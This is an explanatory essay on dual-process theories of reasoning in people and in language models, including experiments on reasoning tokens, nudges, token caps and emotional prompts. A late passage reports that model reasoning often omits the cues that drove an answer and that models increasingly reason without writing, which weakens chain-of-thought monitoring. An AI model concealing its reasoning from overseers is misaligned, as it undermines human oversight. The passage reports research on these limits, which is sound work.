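A small loss of working memory doesn't always lead to worse decisions. In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined 32 data sets on choices with uncertain results. Stress made choices worse by 0.26 standard deviations where chasing rewards or taking risks was a losing strategy, as in the Iowa task, but the effect was 0.01 in other situations. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes their two possible explanations: stress makes immediate rewards more attractive, or it prevents people from considering all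 the options.

Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, found across 11 studies that stress did not reliably make people favor the immediate reward when choosing between money now and more money later. The average effect was 0.18 standard deviations, with a margin of error wide enough to include no effect or a moderate one. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, had 120 people make gambling choices on two days, each time after ice water or a harmless substitute, and found that stress had no effect on their choices.

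More recent experiments have not resolved the disagreement. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (2025), stressed people took fewer risks, contrary to Starcke and Brand's average. The researchers note that the safe option had a guaranteed payout and so required less thought. Both results could therefore occur because stressed people chose the easier option, which was risky in some tasks and safe in others. Because this explanation fits either result, testing it would require a separate measure of effort.

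Few researchers have given stressed people the conflict problems that dual-process theorists use. *Performance Under Stress* (2018) reports that stressed people took longer to abandon the bad decks in the Iowa task and scored lower on the Cognitive Reflection Test, as an earlier study had found. This result is expected if stress acts like a deadline. However, the test does not include no-conflict problems for comparison, so stress may have made the arithmetic harder instead of making people less likely to question their first answer.

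In *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016) gave 119 students tasks that included resisting framing effects and judging the limits of their own knowledge. Students who had first given a speech to stern evaluators scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than those who had read a scientific article aloud. The confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.79, so the benefit could be tiny, and the finding needs a larger replication. Scores also varied more in the stressed group, perhaps because stress helps some people much more than others.

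Stress might also affect whether people notice their mistakes. In *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* (2020), 46 men took either a placebo or hydrocortisone, a drug form of the stress hormone cortisol. The drug did not make them feel stressed or do worse on a visual judgment task, but it made them worse at telling how well they were doing. If the same happened with the bat-and-ball problem, a stressed person might be as likely as anyone to think of 10 cents but less likely to doubt it. A visual task alone can't show this, but a two-response experiment that recorded confidence after stress could test it.

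### Logic and emotional topics

Emotional topics sometimes make people less logical. In 2004, Isabelle Blanchette and Anne Richards gave people "if … then" arguments and found more errors when the arguments contained emotional words. People also made more errors with neutral words that the researchers had repeatedly paired with emotional pictures. This second result matters because emotional words also differ from neutral ones in meaning, which could change how people interpret an argument, while pairing a neutral word with a picture changes mainly the feeling it evokes.

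Other experiments have found that emotion can improve reasoning. After the London bombings of July 2005, Blanchette and colleagues gave syllogisms to people in London and Manchester, England, and in London, Ontario. Participants in London, England, reported stronger emotions than the others but judged arguments about terrorism more accurately. In 2011, Vinod Goel and Oshin Vartanian found that unpleasant, offensive content could reduce belief bias, apparently because it made people examine an argument more carefully.

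Personal relevance may explain part of the difference. Londoners had a reason to think about terrorism, and their feelings concerned the subject of the problem. A word made unpleasant in a laboratory also provokes feeling, but it doesn't motivate people to reason better. The comparison between cities is weak evidence for this, though, because Londoners had probably also read and talked more about the attacks, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to cities.

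### Motivated reasoning and numeracy

People can also reason carefully to reach the conclusion they want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva with a paper strip that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed color. Students who believed this was bad news made more effort than those who believed it was good news, but only because they disliked the result. They waited longer before accepting it and were more likely to test themselves again.

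If people use deliberation this way, those who are best at it might be the most biased. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested the idea on 1,111 Americans, in a paper that first circulated in 2013. They showed some of them the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

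Only 75 percent of the people who used the cream got better (223 out of 298), compared with 84 percent of those who didn't (107 out of 128), so the table doesn't show that the cream works. The wrong answer is tempting because 223 is the largest number in the table. More than half of the participants misread such tables. People who scored well on a test of numeracy, or skill with numbers, misread them less often.

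Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether cities that banned concealed handguns had more or less crime. Here numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it supported their side than when it didn't, compared with a gap of 25 points among less numerate people.

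In Kahan and colleagues' explanation, fast thinking still contributes to the error. Numerate people accept the tempting answer when they like it, and calculate the percentages only when they don't. They make the usual mistake of keeping a first impression, but whether they check it depends on their politics. In the saliva experiment, by contrast, people put extra effort into resisting a result that seemed clear. Both are motivated reasoning, but more deliberation would help with the first and might not help with the second.

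Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Kahan and Peters reported a successful replication of their own. In a large 2021 replication by Emil Persson and colleagues, people again read tables in ways that suited their politics, but there was no clear sign that numerate people did so more. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the American public. So the political bias is better established than the claim that numeracy makes it worse.

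Even the political bias may not be entirely motivated. Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand point out that political allegiance usually goes together with earlier beliefs about the facts. Someone who has read ten studies finding that gun bans reduce crime has good reason to double-check an eleventh that finds the opposite. They may check the table because the result is surprising rather than unwelcome. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would have to find people who want a conclusion to be true but don't already believe it.

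Two-response experiments test more directly what deliberation does to political judgment. In a 2020 experiment by Bago, Rand and Pennycook, people judged true and false news headlines, then judged them again after more thought. The second time, they believed fewer false headlines, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. If people mainly used deliberation to defend their side, they should have believed more of the false headlines that suited them. Many of the false headlines were implausible, so a little thought was enough to raise doubts. A table of crime figures is harder to judge, because a person who doesn't know to compare percentages could study it for a long time without finding anything wrong.

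## Tests of language models: more reasoning, less time and emotional prompts

Researchers can come closer to switching off deliberation in a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, than in a person. A model can answer the bat-and-ball problem with a price straight away, or write out some algebra first. Developers train reasoning models to write intermediate steps before they answer, and many of these models let users limit the steps or turn them off. Models produce text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and researchers can count the reasoning tokens a model produces before its answer. They can only guess how much a person deliberates within a ten-second deadline.

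Many researchers treat a direct answer as the counterpart of System 1 and written reasoning as the counterpart of System 2. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) uses the analogy only to describe behavior and doesn't claim that models have either system. Researchers also differ on whether the same chatbot counts as System 1 or System 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) counts every model that generates text token by token as System 2, and reserves System 1 for programs that pick an option without writing anything. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2026) says that language models can be considered System 1 machines by design, because they learn statistical associations.

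The common version of the analogy makes testable predictions. Reasoning models should show less bias than similar models that answer directly, and their bias should shrink as they write more. Cutting the reasoning short should bring the errors back.

Much of the idea comes from two 2023 papers. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found that GPT-3, an early language model, made several human-like errors, such as tending to answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that such errors had largely disappeared in ChatGPT. Both models are long out of date, and comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning because their training also differed.

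### More reasoning and the same biases

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the questions fixed. The questions were 30 short scenarios about managers' decisions, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it), the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) and confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes).

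Each scenario had a control version and a version with an added detail, such as an irrelevant number, that should bias the answer. The models answered on a 7-point or 11-point scale. Kraishan tested seven models from four families, requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, and repeated every question ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls.

The bias score compares the average answers to the two versions:

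s = k × (T − C) / (n − 1)

C is the average answer to the control version, T is the average answer to the version with the manipulation, and n is the number of options. The value of k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually show. If a model's average estimate on an 11-point scale is 5.0 without an anchor and 6.6 with a high one, its score is (6.6 − 5.0) / 10 = 0.16. A score of 0 means the manipulation made no difference, and a negative score means it shifted the model's answers in the opposite direction from people's.

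Kraishan also recorded how much each model wrote, which turned out to have little to do with the limit requested.

| Limit requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

*Average reasoning tokens per call*

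Only Claude's reasoning grew much as the limit rose, and even Claude never came near the higher limits. GPT-5.1 reasoned about the same amount at every setting above zero, although the highest limit was eight times the lowest of these, so the requested limit was not a reliable measure of how much it reasoned. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept reasoning when the limit was zero, so Kraishan compared them with related models that answer directly.

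Reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts in any of the four families. The absolute values of their bias scores were 0.031 higher on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so there may be no difference. Bias also didn't reliably fall with more reasoning tokens. Claude's bias stayed flat between 0 and about 800 tokens. GPT-5.1's rose slightly, but it wrote either no reasoning tokens or about 117 on average, so this only compares some reasoning with none.

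The small increase in the reasoning models could be an artifact of the scoring. When the score ignores direction, random variation counts as bias. If a model's answers on an 11-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, two averages of ten answers will differ by about 0.36 points through chance alone. This gives an unbiased model a score of about 0.04. A model with more variable answers would therefore look more biased, at least on questions where its true bias is small.

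The results for the individual biases are more surprising.

| Bias | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | +0.11 to +0.22 |
| Framing | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Availability | −0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |

Only anchoring went in the same direction as in people, and it did so in all seven models. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment went in the opposite direction in all seven. After a correction for testing six biases at once, only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. These models don't respond to framing as people do, but the wording still changes their answers, which a test for only the human pattern might miss.

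Kraishan suggests that training models to give answers people approve of may have overcorrected human biases. He also mentions another possible reading of the loss aversion result, that one would expect a negative score from someone who just chooses the option with the higher average payoff. In that case, the two versions of those questions weren't equivalent, and the score measures good arithmetic rather than bias. This would also explain why the largest score in the table has the widest margin of error, since the five loss aversion questions gave very different results.

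Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering may have helped slightly more than extra reasoning. When Kraishan tried this, anchoring fell on all five anchoring questions, but the average drop was only 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

Five questions per bias is a small sample, and all of them came from one collection of business scenarios. None of the seven models was among the strongest of late 2026. The reasoning was also fairly short, averaging at most about 3,400 tokens on any question, so the experiment doesn't show what tens of thousands of tokens would do. The Claude and GPT-5.1 comparisons best isolate the effect of reasoning, because the same model answered with and without it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 also differ from their counterparts in training.

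### Tasks where reasoning helps

Other researchers have found less bias in reasoning models. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models negotiate prices with a seller instructed to use anchoring. The anchors affected the models, but reasoning models were affected less than others. Kraishan also cites a study by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models were less affected by framing than other models, but did not show a comparable advantage on other biases.

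The anchoring results may conflict because the tasks differ. An opening price in a negotiation is an obvious tactic, so a model that writes about the seller's motives has a reason to discount it, but it has no similar reason to discount a stray number in a business scenario. This is a guess. Models that differ in how much they reason usually also differ in how developers trained them, so neither of Takenami and Knipper's experiments isolates the effect of written reasoning.

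Written reasoning helps most clearly with problems that take many steps. In Hu, Roshan and Varma's *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), models had to work out which two of several variables determined an outcome, given a known logical rule and some observations. The task is like finding which two of 16 switches control a light, with 120 possible pairs. Suppose eight switches are up and the light is on. If the light needs both of its switches up, only the 28 pairs with both switches up remain possible. If it needs exactly one up, 64 pairs remain, so each observation rules out less and the solver has more possibilities to keep track of.

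Hu and colleagues made 3,000 of these puzzles with between 3 and 16 variables. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, stayed close to perfect throughout. DeepSeek-V3, which can also write out its steps but has less training in doing so, got worse on "exactly one" rules as the number of variables grew. When V3 had to answer directly, its accuracy soon fell toward chance or zero. The models mostly tried one pair after another when there were few variables, but tended to eliminate pairs as they read each observation when there were many.

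In these puzzles, the text a model writes works like working memory or a sheet of paper, since the model can look back at the pairs it has ruled out. But Hu and colleagues deliberately removed any statistical shortcut that might suggest an answer, so the puzzles contain no tempting mistake to override. They are more like finding the square root of 19,163 than like the bat-and-ball problem. Reasoning can be essential for a long calculation and still leave an anchor's influence unchanged if no step involves checking whether the anchor is relevant. Similarly, people who give a stereotype too much weight seldom weigh it differently after thinking for longer.

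### Shopping agents and models that write nothing

Companies increasingly let models act for their users, for example by buying groceries on a website. Halimeh and colleagues tested whether nudges, small changes in how a website presents its options, affect these agents. Six models each did 600 shopping trips in a simulated store, choosing one of two products in each of six categories, for 21,600 choices in all. On some trips, the store had already selected one product in each pair. On others, a label said that one product was popular with customers. Half of the agents had reasoning turned off and half had it set to high.

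Halimeh and colleagues expected a preselected default to work mainly on System 1, because accepting it takes no thought. They expected the label to work on System 2, because someone has to read and consider it.

| Condition | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | 49% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Product with a customer label | 96% | 98% |

*Estimated share of choices that went to the target product, which without a nudge was picked at random*

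On average, reasoning made agents slightly less likely to keep the default and slightly more likely to follow the label, but the effect differed greatly between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 48 percent of the time instead of 84 percent. The 48 percent figure is about what we would expect if the default had no influence. GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 99 percent of the time with high reasoning, instead of 91 percent.

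Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changed which parts of the store's design influenced agents but did not make agents more robust. The results for defaults fit the dual-process prediction, but it is less clear that following the label is an error. If the label is true, a shopper with no strong preference between two brands of pasta has a reason to pick the one that other customers liked, whereas a default gives no information about quality. Reasoning could therefore have helped agents ignore an uninformative cue and use an informative one. To test this, an experimenter would need to give agents a preference that conflicts with the label, such as a request for the cheapest product.

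Decision models, a type of program that appeared in 2026, allow a more extreme test. They take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each, without generating text. Their developers market them as "System One" models. Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues ran a similar shopping experiment with three of them in *Nudging Decision Models* (2026). The models chose the preselected product in 97.5 to 99.9 percent of choices and the labeled product in 75 to 96 percent, compared with 47 to 49 percent without a nudge.

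All three decision models were more sensitive to the default than to the label, as one would expect of System 1. But the language models in the earlier experiment followed the label more often than the default, even with reasoning turned off. If a direct answer were always the counterpart of System 1, they too should have been more sensitive to the default. Kaltenpoth and colleagues warn that the instructions and software differed slightly between the two experiments, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

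A model can also pass the classic tests without writing anything. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave the decision model Jev nine cognitive reflection problems, including the bat and ball, 500 times each. It chose the correct answer every time. Jev picked from a list of options, so it didn't have to come up with 5 pence, but the intuitive wrong answer, 10 pence, would have been just as easy to choose.

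Familiarity probably explains part of this success. Three of the nine problems were new versions, which is some evidence of a more general ability. But on a version of the Linda problem, Jev chose the correct answer all 500 times with the original wording and the wrong answer all 500 times with a new one, at about 95 percent confidence. Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more problems that depend on the same rule of probability, and 54 percent of Jev's answers were wrong. It got eleven of the problems right every time and nine wrong every time.

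Meyer and Frederick suspected that some people who solve the bat-and-ball problem quickly are reusing a method they had already worked out. Similarly, a language model whose training data included the Linda problem many times could do well on it without any quick grasp of probability. A test with unfamiliar wording is therefore more informative than a famous one for both people and models.

Jev's final choices also hid some of its biases. In a framing problem, it chose the certain option every time when the outcomes were gains and 97 percent of the time when they were losses. In the original human experiment, that share fell from 72 to 22 percent. Yet the probability Jev gave to the risky option rose by 34 percentage points when the wording changed from gains to losses. In a new version of the problem, that probability fell by 11 points. Jev also showed weak anchoring. When it recommended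 a sentence for a shoplifter after reading the sum of two dice, a 9 instead of a 3 added 0.3 months, compared with about 2.5 months for legal professionals.

### Short allowances and urgent prompts

Experimenters can imitate time pressure on a language model by capping the number of tokens or by saying in the prompt that there is a hurry. Only the cap limits how much the model can write.

In *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked models to work out percentages from counts. When they raised the limit on working from 24 to 160 tokens, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 27 percentage points to a gain of 35, depending on the model and on how the prompt told it to lay out its working. They also expected extra reasoning to help most when a clue in the question gave little information about the answer, but found no reliable sign of this.

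Low token limits can also cut a model off before it answers. In another experiment, Gemma 4 31B had 80 tokens to check a calculation and give a final answer, and it never produced a valid answer. With 336 tokens and a general instruction to check the calculation, it still often ran out of tokens, but every answer it finished was correct. When Du and colleagues stopped the checking themselves and asked for the answer separately, the model got all 72 questions right with a similar limit.

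A token cap is a poor imitation of a deadline. Someone who runs out of time on the bat-and-ball problem can still give the intuitive answer of 10 cents, but a model that hits the cap mid-sentence may give no answer at all. If the experimenter counts this as an error, the model will seem to have needed more reasoning to get the answer right. As in the experiments on cooperation, how researchers handle unfinished or late answers can create the result.

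The experiments by Du and colleagues also resemble the two-response design, since a model first gets a draft answer and then reviews it. One draft has the right fraction, 10 out of 200, but gives the answer as 50 percent instead of 5 percent. The researchers prepared 48 questions and varied whether the fraction and the answer in the draft were right. The table shows how many wrong answers a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, corrected when prompted to check the calculation.

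| What was wrong in the draft | Corrected with a short review (64 tokens) | Corrected with a long review (320 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | 47 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| The fraction and the answer | 5 of 48 | 24 of 48 |

A longer review helped when the model had to go back to the question for new numbers, but did some harm when the draft already contained what the model needed. When everything in the draft was right, the short review kept all 48 correct answers and the long one made three of them wrong. People in two-response experiments also abandon some correct answers when they think again. But the model was checking a draft the researchers had edited, while people were reconsidering their own answers, which Meyer and Frederick found much harder to give up.

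Telling a model to hurry has very little effect by comparison. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 2,017 questions about common sense, mathematics and science. Half the time, the prompt included a line such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." With that line, answers were 10.6 percent shorter on the common-sense questions, 8.4 percent shorter on mathematics and 5.5 percent shorter on science, which had the hardest questions.

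Accuracy on the two easier tests hardly changed. On the science questions, five of the six models did better with the urgent prompt, and the largest gain was from 33.8 to 38.0 percent. That gain is only about eight of the test's 198 questions, so some of the improvement could be luck. Wang and colleagues suggest that brevity may have kept the models from unhelpful detours. If urgency pushed a model back to System 1, one would expect its accuracy to fall instead.

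The models wrote less when told to hurry, but nothing prevented them from writing as much as before. People also tend to reply briefly to someone who says they are in a hurry, so a model could learn this from text without having any sense of time. Wang and colleagues came closer to a real deadline with a game in which a model had to find a bomb on a grid, and 500 tokens of reasoning used up five seconds of the countdown. Some models wrote less at each step as time ran out, while others barely changed. All of the models are several generations old, and the questions weren't conflict problems, so these results provide little evidence about whether time pressure would make a model more likely to give the tempting answer.

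### Emotional prompts and representations of emotion

Experimenters have also tried prompts that would upset or motivate a person. In 2023, Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave more prejudiced answers after anxiety-inducing text. The same year, Cheng Li and colleagues reported that adding a sentence such as "This is very important to my career" often improved models' performance. These were early models, and the idea that emotion weakens deliberation can't explain both results. A simpler explanation is that a model continues the text it is given. Anxious text may make other negative statements more likely to follow, and a remark about someone's career may make a careful reply more likely.

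In such experiments, small changes of wording can matter as much as the emotion. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) examines how often three small models gave up correct factual answers under pressure from a prompt. Two people independently wrote six versions of the prompt each. With the new versions, the rate at which the three models gave up correct answers was on average 13, 22 and 29 percentage points lower than with the standard version. For one model, the results for individual versions ranged from 22 points lower to 8 points higher than the standard. Comparing a single threatening sentence with a single calm one therefore doesn't show whether the threat or the phrasing made the difference.

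Researchers can also look for emotion inside a model. A model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and some patterns in these numbers go along with particular ideas, such as fear. A probe is a simple program that tries to detect such a pattern. In steering, researchers strengthen or weaken the pattern and check whether the model's output changes. If it does, the pattern helps produce the output rather than just accompanying it.

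*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that this is still a long way from showing that a model feels anything, because an internal feature "can influence behavior without producing phenomenal experience", meaning without the model experiencing anything. Human writing is full of fear, anger and joy, so a model that predicts it well will probably represent how these emotions are related. The fear it represents may belong to a character in a story or to the user. Steering doesn't show whether the model feels an emotion, because a model uses representations of all kinds of ideas to choose its next words, and strengthening any of them can change what it writes. Better evidence that a model has its own emotion would be a state that tracks what has happened to the model and that the emotional concepts in its training text can't fully explain.

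Whether or not a model feels anything, steering could isolate the effect of fear on reasoning. This is difficult in people because stress and fear affect many things at once, including attention, hormones and motivation. Researchers could strengthen only the model's representation of fear, then compare its answers on conflict and no-conflict problems. More errors on both would suggest that steering had damaged its performance in general. If the model gave the tempting answer more often on conflict problems alone, that would be closer to the dual-process prediction about emotion, though people might differ from models.

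### Where the analogy breaks down

The analogy assumes that a model's written reasoning is the process that produces its answer, which isn't always true. Kraishan cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models wrote plausible explanations for answers that depended on cues the explanations never mentioned. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when a hint in the prompt changed a reasoning model's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only a minority of the time.

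This kind of written reasoning is more like the after-the-fact justifications that Wason and Evans collected in the four-card task than like System 2 correcting a first answer. This similarity could explain why more reasoning didn't reduce anchoring in Kraishan's experiment. If the anchor influences the answer in a way the text doesn't describe, writing more text won't necessarily reveal that influence. The instruction to restate the numbers at least makes the model write the anchor down.

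A model can also do difficult work without writing it down. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test in which models solved mathematics problems with no written steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take such a student 6 minutes or less.

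OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of a model's ability to reason without writing to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better are also better at this kind of reasoning, and some changes in how developers build a model improve it too.

So turning off written reasoning doesn't turn off reasoning. It was fairly safe to treat a direct answer from GPT-3 as a quick association, but when a model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down, its direct answer may be the result of many hidden steps. Counting reasoning tokens measures how much a model wrote, which is an increasingly poor measure of how much it computed. De Neys has the same problem with human deadlines, because people who answer quickly may still have deliberated.

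A third difficulty is that models may make human-like errors for different reasons than people do. In the simple dual-process account, people accept 10 cents because checking takes effort, but a model doesn't get tired or bored, or want to save itself trouble. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) identifies one source of biases in language models as the text they learn from, which reflects the errors of the people who wrote it. If thousands of web pages give 10 cents as the intuitive answer, a model can learn to produce it without any reluctance to do the algebra.

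Imitation can't fully explain the models' errors, because Kraishan's models responded to framing in the opposite direction from people. Later training matters too, since Itay Itzhak and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions can introduce new biases. An error that looks the same in a person and a model may therefore have different causes, and a remedy that works for one may fail for the other.

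Abramski and colleagues looked for a difference between System 1 and System 2 in how people and models connect words. They built one network from free associations, such as "doctor" and "sick", to represent System 1. For System 2, they used dictionary definitions and categories, such as "a doctor is a medical professional". Then they measured how strongly each network linked gender to stereotypes. For people, the definitions and categories carried less gender bias than the associations. Two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed no consistent pattern.

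Abramski and colleagues infer that structured knowledge helps to regulate bias in people but not in these models. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the human associations came from thousands of volunteers, while the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference work that specialists compiled. WordNet's lower bias may reflect careful editing more than the way an ordinary person thinks when they slow down.
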